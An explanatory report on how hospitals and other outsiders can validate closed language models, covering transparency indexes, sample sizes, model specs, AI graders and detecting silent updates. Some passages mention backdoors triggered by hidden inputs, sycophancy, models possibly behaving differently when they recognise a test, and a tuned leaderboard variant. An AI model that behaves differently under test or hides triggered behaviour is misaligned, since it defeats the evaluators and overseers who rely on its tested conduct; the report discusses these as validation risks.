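# Whether users can validate AI models when developers withhold data sources, design principles and auditing tools

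## What validation requires and what developers keep back

Validating an AI model means gathering enough evidence to accept or reject a stated claim about it for a stated use. Most of the models in question are large language models, which are programs that produce text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training on a very large body of text. A few companies build the most capable models, and their customers mostly use them over the internet, sending text and paying for the replies. These customers usually don't know which text the developer trained the model on, how it designed and adjusted the model, or what tools it used to test the model before release. Researchers and journalists who examine a model without the developer's cooperation are in the same position. This report calls all three groups outsiders.

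### A claim, a use and the evidence

Validation ties a claim to a use and a body of evidence, and a change in any of these can undo the result. Suppose doctors at one hospital check 500 summaries that a model wrote about adult surgical patients and find two dangerous errors. That is decent evidence about the model's summaries for such patients at that hospital, but poor evidence about its summaries for newborns. An error rate that is tolerable when a doctor reads every draft may be intolerable when the drafts go straight to patients. Calling a model "validated" therefore makes little sense without saying for what. How much evidence is enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. Ideally, whoever will rely on the model sets that standard before seeing any results.

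An explanation gives the reasons why a model produced a particular output. A hospital could establish a model's error rate without any explanations, and explanations alone would not establish it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them. If a model leaves an allergy out of a summary and a doctor asks it why, the reply is more generated text, and the doctor has no good reason to treat it as an account of what caused the omission.

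Trust is a willingness to rely on something, and people extend it for many reasons, including a company's reputation. Validation can justify or undermine that trust. An audit is one way to get evidence for validation. The auditor conducts a structured examination of a model or its developer against a stated standard and reports the result.

### Kinds of access

How much an examiner can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs, which is roughly what a paying customer can do. This is enough to run a test set, a collection of inputs for which the examiner knows what a good answer looks like, and count the mistakes. The examiner can also search by hand for inputs that make the model misbehave. Some services return a little more, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. Casper and colleagues class this as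 "grey-box" access.

White-box access means that the examiner can run the model and inspect its weights and activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An examiner with black-box access can tell the model that the user is conservative in one conversation and liberal in another, then compare the answers. If the answers match, the examiner has learned only about those conversations. An examiner with white-box access can train a second program to predict the user's politics from the activations. If that program does no better than chance, the model probably does not represent the user's politics in a form that could shift its answers. This is stronger evidence against sycophancy than any number of matching answers, though the program may have missed information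 that was there.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made the model: data, code, methods, documents and internal test results. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets in which researchers found hateful material, sexual material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked. Smaller facts help too; for example, an examiner who learns that an unrepresentative group supplied the human-written training examples knows which social biases to test for first.

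Having one of these kinds of access does not guarantee having the others. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but they usually still know nothing about its training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code.

### A hospital and its questions

Suppose a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year. Each leaves with a discharge summary, a page or two telling the family doctor what was wrong, what the hospital did and which medicines the patient should take. The hospital wants a language model to draft these summaries from the patient's notes, and a hospital doctor to correct and sign each draft. The leading candidate is a closed model, available only through the developer's online service. The developer advertises a score of 85% on a public set of 1,000 medical exam questions. The hospital will accept the model only if fewer than 1%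 of drafts contain a serious error, meaning one that could change a patient's treatment, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. Even at that rate, the doctors might have to catch nearly 200 such drafts a year.

The hospital has five questions, and they need quite different things from the developer.

| The hospital's question | What it would need from the developer | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
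| 1. Are serious errors below 1%? | Use of the service for a test on the hospital's own notes; internal results on similar tasks would help to aim the test | Black-box |
| 2. Does the model serve patient groups equally well? | The same, and ideally the languages and populations in the training data | Black-box, with help from outside-the-box |
| 3. Is the model in use the one the hospital tested? | An exact version for every answer, notice of each change, and some proof that both are true | Outside-the-box |
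| 4. Did the developer train it on the test questions or on patient records? | The training data, or else a list of sources and a measured overlap with the test | Outside-the-box |
| 5. Does it hide unwanted behaviour? | The weights and activations, and an account of the training | White-box and outside-the-box |

The hospital holds most of the evidence for the first two questions, because it has the notes and employs people who can mark the drafts. The other questions concern events on the developer's side. The fifth is the hardest because it includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain that trigger.

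The fourth question covers both patient records and test questions in the training data. Patient records matter because language models can reproduce passages of their training text, including personal details. Test questions matter because their presence in the training data, called train-test overlap, inflates test scores. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 exam questions were in the training data and the model answered all 300 correctly from memory. If it scored 85% overall, it answered 550 of the other 700 correctly, or about 79%. Without the overlap figure, a reader of the advertisement cannot tell whether the model scored 79% or 85% on new questions.

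### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic record of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly American university researchers has compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a general model that others adapt to many tasks, and large language models are the main example. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition as of early December 2026. Each indicator is a specific piece of information that a company might disclose. Of these, 34 concern how the model is made, 30 the model itself and its tests, and 36 its use after release.

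The team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to prepare reports on their own practices, and the team used public sources to compile reports on six more that were too important to leave out. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies then saw their draft scores and could add or correct information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

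The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make the best-known models, scored in between and averaged 36.

Companies disclosed least about their training data. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether an outsider could replicate it. Companies met 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 met none. They averaged 31% on the indicators for how they acquired the data. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, so a hospital trying to learn whether a developer bought clinical records will rarely find the answer in published documents.

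Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, also published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. Only IBM did so for tests of risk. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data. The companies disclosed more on the hospital's third question. All of them published a log of changes to their models, but at least six had no public protocol for how they number and retire versions. A change log is also the developer's own account, and an outsider cannot tell from it which version produced a given answer.

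The average for 2024 was 58, but the fall does not necessarily show a retreat by the whole industry, because both the criteria and the set of companies changed. Stanford University (2025) noted the change in criteria when it announced the figures. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of older ones, and nine stayed the same. The team had also made several indicators stricter. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 on the scores listed in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the drop.

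Some of the retreat is still real. Seven of the nine companies that the team scored in both years scored lower in the second, and Wan and colleagues list facts that companies gave in 2024 and withheld in 2025. These specific omissions are better evidence of the retreat than the average scores. AI21 Labs, for example, gave the size of its training corpus as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025.

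The Index measures only what companies disclose publicly, and its ranking partly reflects the effort they put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the Index team, partly because they used the reports to release information that had not been public. *Silent Updates (2026)*, which scores what providers reveal about changes to models after release, similarly cautions that a low score reflects missing public evidence and does not indicate misconduct.

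Like the Index, newer studies of downloadable models find incomplete disclosure. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 open releases, with a cutoff at the end of August 2026. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 indicators on average, while the 14 with substantial access to data and code met 16.1, partly because of how the researchers sorted them. None of the 41 met the standard for train-test overlap, although some developers had measured overlap for selected tests. Islam and Zaman also compared releases with their predecessors in the same family and found that disclosure fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in six. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

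More lenient criteria produce higher figures but a similar ranking of topics. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 39 language models for the German public sector, the models averaged 97% for documentation of architecture and 48.4% for documentation of training and data. Only seven of the models had a complete account of how the developer selected and cleaned the data.

Switching to an open-weight model would let the hospital run white-box tests but leave most of its fourth question unanswered. With a fully open model, the hospital or anyone else could search the released data for the exam questions, even if the developer never measured the overlap.

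### Why developers withhold

The turning point came in March 2023, when OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report describes GPT-4 as a standard type of model, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Other developers were still publishing more. Meta's report on its first Llama model, from the same year, named the data sources and the proportion of each, but Islam and Zaman show that Meta's later Llama reports contain no equivalent breakdown.

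OpenAI disclosed some information relevant to validation. It reported that the model had seen a minority of the exam problems during training, and said it had scored each exam with and without those problems and published the lower score. It also reported that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it dropped those results. It said it was committed to independent auditing and promised to share more technical detail with selected third parties. But because the dataset was secret, readers could not verify the overlap checks themselves.

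Trade secrecy is still the reason companies give most readily. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with one stock sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued more specifically that exact figures for computing power, together with the model's design and a summary of its data, would let competitors work out its approach.

Google also argued on security grounds that the same figures could help bad actors reverse-engineer the model and find its weaknesses. Details of the training data, it said, could help someone poison it by planting harmful text where the developer is likely to collect it. Giving examiners access to the model itself raises another worry, which Casper and colleagues take seriously. If an examiner's copy of the weights leaked, people could misuse the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

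Privacy is a different kind of reason for withholding data because it protects people other than the company. Developers train on conversations from their own products as well as on web pages, and publishing those conversations would expose their users, just as publishing patient records would expose patients. This is a good reason to keep such records private, but a much weaker one for refusing to say whether the training data contains any.

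Companies do not usually give copyright as a reason for withholding their data sources. Wan and colleagues infer this motive from the companies' incentives, since several developers face lawsuits in which a list of sources could be used as evidence against them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The inference is plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows how much the fear of litigation matters compared with the reasons they state.

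These reasons justify withholding some items more than others. They are strongest for the full recipe (the data mixture, design and training method), which a rival could copy. They are weak for train-test overlap, because a developer could publish one percentage for each test and reveal almost nothing about how it built the model. IBM met all 34 indicators on the making of its model, so full disclosure is possible for a commercial developer. But IBM may risk less by disclosing than other developers would. It put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, and a frontier developer has more to lose from imitation.

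Company leaders have lately promised more transparency. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting to be "extremely transparent", and replies that companies could start immediately by disclosing the computing power behind each model. California and the European Union already require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these summaries do not reveal the practices and reasoning behind the data.

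The hospital has one advantage over the general public because it is a business customer. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than double the average of those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers press harder for information because they take on the model's risks. A developer may therefore be willing to negotiate over some of the information it doesn't publish, and the hospital can ask for the overlap figure, the list of data sources and advance notice of changes before it signs a contract.

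## Testing a model through its answers alone

The hospital can start on its first two questions, how often the model makes serious errors and how it treats different patient groups, before the developer discloses anything. Several years ago, researchers at an American hospital tested a closed model without its developer's help.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software to hospitals, also sold them a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what later happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does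 not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At an alert level that Epic recommended, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before deploying the model. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. But in 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

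### Turning the claim into a rate

A claim such as "the model is safe for our patients" has to be stated in measurable terms before anyone can test it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a test between two hypotheses, that the model meets a stated limit and that it does not. The hospital would measure the share of drafts with a serious error against a limit of 1%. It also has to decide which hypothesis to presume true until the evidence is strong enough to overturn it.

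That choice can change the verdict. Suppose the hospital tests 300 drafts and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly overturning its presumption. If it presumes that the model meets the limit, it needs at least seven serious errors to reject the model. Six are not enough, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce six or more about 8% of the time, which exceeds the accepted 5% risk. If the hospital presumes that the model fails, a single error is enough to withhold approval. The verdict therefore depends on the presumption for any result from one to six errors.

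The presumption also affects what companies disclose. Cen and Alur discuss a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify whether auditors should presume that a tool is fair or unfair. Its owner benefits from giving them more data only if they presume that it is unfair, because the owner then needs the data to pass. The hospital can choose its own presumption, and because its patients are at risk, it has good reason to presume that the model is unfit.

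The hospital should draw its test cases at random from its own recent discharges, because a doctor who picks "typical" patients will tend to leave out the long stays and contradictory notes where errors are most likely. Public exam questions are a poor substitute because they test medical knowledge rather than faithful summarising, and the model's score may be inflated if it saw the questions in training. The hospital should also test with the service, instructions and settings it plans to use on the wards. Three drafts from each of 100 notes do not make 300 independent cases, because drafts of the same notes tend to share errors.

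Before anyone reads a draft, the hospital should write down which errors count as serious, how it will settle disagreements between markers, and what result it will accept. Otherwise, staff who like the model can decide afterwards that a missing allergy was minor.

It should also limit how many tests it runs. If it tried ten models, each with a true error rate of 1%, on 300 fresh drafts apiece, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one made no errors. Cen and Alur list repeated testing among the limits of their framework. One remedy is to choose the model and its instructions using one set of notes and run the final test on another.

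### What 300 summaries can show

Suppose the doctors find no serious errors in 300 drafts. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of 300 clean drafts would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The hospital can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, which just meets its standard. When no errors are found, dividing three by the number of cases approximates this bound.

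Two serious errors in 300 would give a 95% upper bound of about 2.1%, or up to 420 dangerous drafts a year among 20,000, although the observed rate of 0.67% would be well below the limit. Even one error would give a bound of about 1.6%.

A test that requires 300 drafts with no errors can reject good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some errors and still keep the upper bound on the error rate under 1%.

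| Drafts tested | Most serious errors allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |

Two thousand drafts cover about five weeks of discharges. At 15 minutes a draft, doctors would need 500 hours to read each one once. That is a lot of time, but the hospital can weigh it against 20,000 summaries a year.

No affordable test of this kind can rule out very rare failures. An error that occurs once in 10,000 drafts would happen about twice a year at this hospital. A test of 300 drafts has a 3% chance of including such an error, and a test of 2,000 has an 18% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need to check about 30,000 drafts, the number it produces in a year and a half, and find no such error.

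The hospital can find rare failures faster by testing difficult cases, such as patients with several allergies or with kidney disease that changes their doses. However, the error rate among these cases is a poor estimate of the rate among all patients, and the cases are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

### Comparing groups of patients

An acceptable average can hide a high error rate in one group. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018). They tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7%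 of darker-skinned women.

All three companies released new versions within months. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. Publicity seems to have led to improvements mainly at the companies the original study had named.

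Gaps as large as those in *Gender Shades* show up in a few dozen cases per group. The hospital is looking for much smaller ones. Suppose it suspects that the model makes serious errors in 2% of drafts for most patients but in 4% for patients who speak through an interpreter. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the test's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm (its significance level). The usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

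*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. With 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 drafts in each group. Telling 0.5% from 1% would take nearly 4,700. If 1,000 of the hospital's patients a year need an interpreter, it would have to use notes from more than one year for the easier comparison and almost five years for the harder one. It should also sample this group separately, since a random 2,000 discharges would include only about 100 of them.

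In a smaller test, with 300 drafts per group, the hospital would detect a real difference between error rates of 2% and 4% only about 30% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the model serves both groups equally well. The hospital would do better to state the largest gap it would tolerate, say one percentage point, and check whether the interval for the difference stays within that limit. If both groups had a 1% error rate in 1,140 drafts each, the interval would run from about −0.8 to +0.8 points, and the model would pass.

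The hospital can also compare drafts more directly because it chooses the inputs. It could take 200 sets of notes, change only the patient's sex or first language, and check whether the paired drafts differ more than drafts from two runs of the same notes. This needs fewer cases, but it misses any disadvantage that comes from the notes themselves. Notes taken through an interpreter may be shorter or vaguer, and the model may handle them badly even when the recorded language is changed.

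### Published principles as a standard

Markers can check doses and allergies against the patient's notes, but the notes do not show how the model should behave when two entries conflict or when a doctor asks it to leave out a doubt. Some developers publish general principles for such situations. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Some of the Model Spec's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that customers and users can change. If the model invents a blood-pressure reading, the hospital can report that it broke a published standard of honesty, a complaint that is harder for the developer to dismiss as a matter of taste.

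OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the company also dropped most of its style rules and admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The Spec is a target, which OpenAI usually intends to be up to three months ahead of current behaviour. A hospital that relies on the Spec therefore needs evidence that the model meets it, and should note which version of the Spec a test used.

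Outsiders began to supply that evidence in 2025. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used one AI model to write 20 test prompts for each rule in the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used other models to judge the answers. Its deliberately modest standard was that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own rules, as judged by the developer's own model. Anthropic's model did so in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The Google figure may be less meaningful because the researchers used rules written for an older system, Sparrow. Chan doubts whether those rules still apply to Google's models (*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*).

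In later tests, newer models followed the rules more closely. OpenAI published its own test suite in March 2026, with 596 prompts covering all the text-only parts of its Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested models under pressure in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 violated Anthropic's principles in 15.0% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 2.0%. On OpenAI's Spec, the violation rate fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

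The trend is consistent, but the failure rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's simple, everyday prompts but only 11.7% of the cases in a study designed to provoke failures. The two teams chose prompts and defined failure differently, and neither drew a random sample of real use. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking their absolute scores too seriously. The hospital cannot read 87% compliance as a 13% error rate for discharge summaries, but it can use such studies to decide where to look for errors. For example, Jakkli and colleagues found that the remaining failures included invented figures with false precision, which in a discharge summary could be a wrong dose.

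The standard can itself be faulty. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The team then looked for requests on which five OpenAI models gave very different answers. All five broke OpenAI's Model Spec on 5.1% of these requests, compared with 1.1% of a random selection, and the researchers traced many of these failures to rules that conflict with each other or allow more than one reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the new examples in the October version have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

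Many developers publish no such principles. OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Constantin notes that Microsoft followed in September 2026. If the hospital's developer does not, the hospital can write its own. Chan suggests that rules from the organisations that deploy a model could be more useful than the developer's, because a developer with a wide range of customers is unlikely to cover one profession's needs. A page might be enough for discharge summaries:

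- Every medicine and dose in the draft matches the latest entry in the notes.
- Every recorded allergy appears.
- The draft contains no diagnosis that the notes do not support.
- Where two entries conflict, the draft points out the conflict.

The hospital needs rules like these even if the developer has published its principles, since markers cannot tell from a general document whether leaving out a stopped medicine counts as serious. The hospital could also put these rules in the contract. But if the developer has published nothing, the hospital cannot know whether an odd behaviour is a defect or a design choice, and it may have to complain before it learns that the developer does not intend to change it.

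### Who marks the drafts

Two doctors could mark each draft independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The hospital could mix in summaries that its doctors wrote, without telling the markers which are which. This would guard against prejudice for or against the model and show how often the doctors themselves make serious errors. Williams and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, using 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers rated the two kinds of summary about equally for overall quality, but found an average of 2.9 errors per summary in the model's and 1.8 in the physicians', a difference that would have been missed by asking doctors only whether they liked the drafts.

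An AI marker is much cheaper, but small flaws in it can badly distort the measured error rate when errors are rare. Suppose the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, and the marker catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of good drafts. Among 2,000 drafts, it would flag eight of the ten real errors and about 20 good drafts. The apparent rate would be 1.4%, so the hospital would reject a model that was well within its limit. A marker that flagged no good drafts but missed 40% of errors would do the opposite, making a true rate of 1.5% look like 0.9%.

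A doctor can easily remove the false alarms by reading the 28 flagged drafts. The two missed errors are harder to find because they are among the nearly 2,000 drafts that the marker passed. The hospital can estimate how many errors the marker misses by inserting known errors, such as a changed dose, into drafts that doctors have already checked, and counting how many the marker finds. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones.

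AI judges also misread rules. Under the version of the Spec that Ahmed and colleagues used, models were supposed to help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the AI judges marked the answers as violations, even though CPR could have saved the person. Zhang and colleagues gave three leading models the full Spec and asked each to judge the same answers. Any two agreed only about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement.

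OpenAI's test suite shows how to reduce this problem. Each prompt comes with a short note on what would count as compliance, and researchers checked that grading with the notes matched human labels on sample answers. The AI grader scores each answer five times on a seven-point scale, and the median is the final score. Guo and Wolfe found that the notes made grading more accurate. The grader is still an OpenAI model judging other OpenAI models, but this may matter less than one would expect, because Ahmed and colleagues got similar results when they averaged the scores of AI judges from three companies.

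### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to the version tested, and a newer version may be worse. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a test of models doing workplace tasks, recorded violations in 918 of 2,304 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 was in the worst tier, with violations in more than half of its runs, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. The four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of their runs, and three repeats of the tests were not enough to rank them. A hospital comparing an old version with a new one is likely to find similar ties.

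Running both versions on the same notes makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cancel out. The hospital should add some new notes each time, since its staff may have adjusted their instructions until the model did well on the old notes.

Everyday use can provide further evidence between formal tests. The hospital discharges about 385 patients a week, so a model with a 0.5% error rate would produce about two serious errors a week, and one with a 2% rate nearly eight. If doctors record every serious error they correct, a jump of that size should be noticeable within a week or two. But doctors who have grown used to good drafts may read them less carefully, and the count would then fall even if the model had not improved. Planting occasional errors would help to check for this too.

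### How far behaviour can settle the matter

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the finished model. The same training data can yield models that differ greatly in accuracy and fairness, depending on the design and settings, so examining the data or the training method can only suggest how a model will behave. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Black-box testing also reveals no trade secrets, can be done before the model goes into use, can cover situations that have not yet arisen, and does not have to change when the developer changes the design.

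Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, also put tested results ahead of explanations, partly because a poor explanation can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. They would still require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant, and they do not want the priority on testing to excuse secrecy.

This argument is convincing for the hospital's first question. Marking 2,000 drafts carefully would show what share contain a serious error, which a complete copy of the training data would not. The Michigan researchers and the *Gender Shades* team succeeded because they also had large samples and knew the right answers independently of the companies. The same method can answer the second question if the hospital can find enough patients in each group.

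Cen and Alur go too far, however, when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. A developer could serve testers a special version, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Jakkli and colleagues could not rule out test recognition as a cause of the improvement they measured. Cen and Alur name manipulation as a problem for future work, and accept that answers alone cannot show a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by using real notes in their usual form and spreading the requests over ordinary working days, but this would not help if the developer replaced the model the following week.

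## Checking which model is being served

In January the hospital's doctors finish marking the drafts, and the model passes. In March they ask the hospital's third question, whether the same model is still writing the summaries. Developers often change their products, mostly for ordinary reasons, so a test result can become outdated even if no one means to deceive anyone.

### Why a test result expires

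Customers' software reaches a model through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving answers, and asks for the model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases that the developer moves to newer models. According to *Silent Updates*, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. All nine developers in that survey had versioned names, but only five documented one that a customer could hold fixed, and only two published a list of which version each alias stood for.

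A developer can change a model without changing its name. It can compress the model by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which makes it cheaper to run and slightly alters its answers. It can route requests among several models according to difficulty or load, and none of the nine developers disclosed in its answers which model had handled a request. It can also edit the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before the customer's text. On three occasions in 2025, users of the Grok chatbot on the social network X received a version with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

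Outside researchers have found models' behaviour changing while the name stayed the same, but they have rarely confirmed the cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. That name was an alias, but the behaviour of a dated version may also change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in eight runs of a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but they could not see OpenAI's servers, and a fault in their own software could also produce eight results of exactly zero.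 Chauvin and colleagues had monitored the same dated version from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

### Versions prepared for testers

Sometimes the tested model and the released model differ from the start. LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a public ranking. In spring 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned this version to appeal to voters, and users who tried the public release noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style, as Digital Watch reported in *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

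Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. According to AiNews, LMArena then scored the unmodified model, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

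Meta had also tried many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to the release. LMArena let some companies test variants privately and publish only their preferred variant's score. Every score contains some luck, so the best of many tends to be too high. To show the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, as expected. If a company entered 27 identical copies, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, the top score would be about 21 points too high on average. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models, but this does not affect the statistical argument.

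LMArena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this missed the main point, because a developer could still use the scores to choose which model to release. In a longer reply, LMArena said that fresh votes quickly remove the bias. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Fresh votes correct for luck, but they cannot show whether a style that pleases voters is useful in a hospital, and they do not help when a developer releases something other than what it tested.

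### Comparing two sets of answers

An examiner can check for a change by collecting answers to the same prompts from two providers, or from one provider at two times, and testing whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One answer to each prompt is too few because a language model's output is partly random. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that when they repeated prompts to a single version of a GPT model, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

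Suppose the hospital invents a set of notes in which the need for an early blood test is debatable, and asks the model whether the patient needs one, yes or no. It asks 100 times in January, each time in a fresh conversation with the same settings, and gets 62 yeses. In March it gets 45. If nothing had changed, both batches would share one underlying rate, and the best estimate of it is 107 out of 200, or 53.5%. The standard error of the difference between two such batches is

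√[0.535 × 0.465 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.071

The observed difference of 0.17 is about 2.4 times its standard error, a ratio called *z*. An unchanged model would produce a difference at least this big, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time (a p-value of about 0.016).

The hospital could also get a p-value by shuffling. It writes each of the 200 answers on a card without the month, shuffles the cards, deals them into two piles of 100 and notes the difference in the number of yeses. After thousands of repeats, the p-value is the share of deals with a difference of 17 or more. Here it would be a little over 0.02, which differs from the formula's result because the formula is an approximation that ignores that yeses come in whole numbers.

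This is fair evidence that something changed, but the cause could be a different model, compression, an edited system prompt or an update to the hospital's own software. It does not mean that there is a 98% chance of a new model, and it does not measure the quality of the summaries. As in the comparison of patient groups, a high p-value would have been weak evidence of no difference, because with 100 answers in each batch, the hospital would miss a real shift from 50% to 55% almost nine times out of ten.

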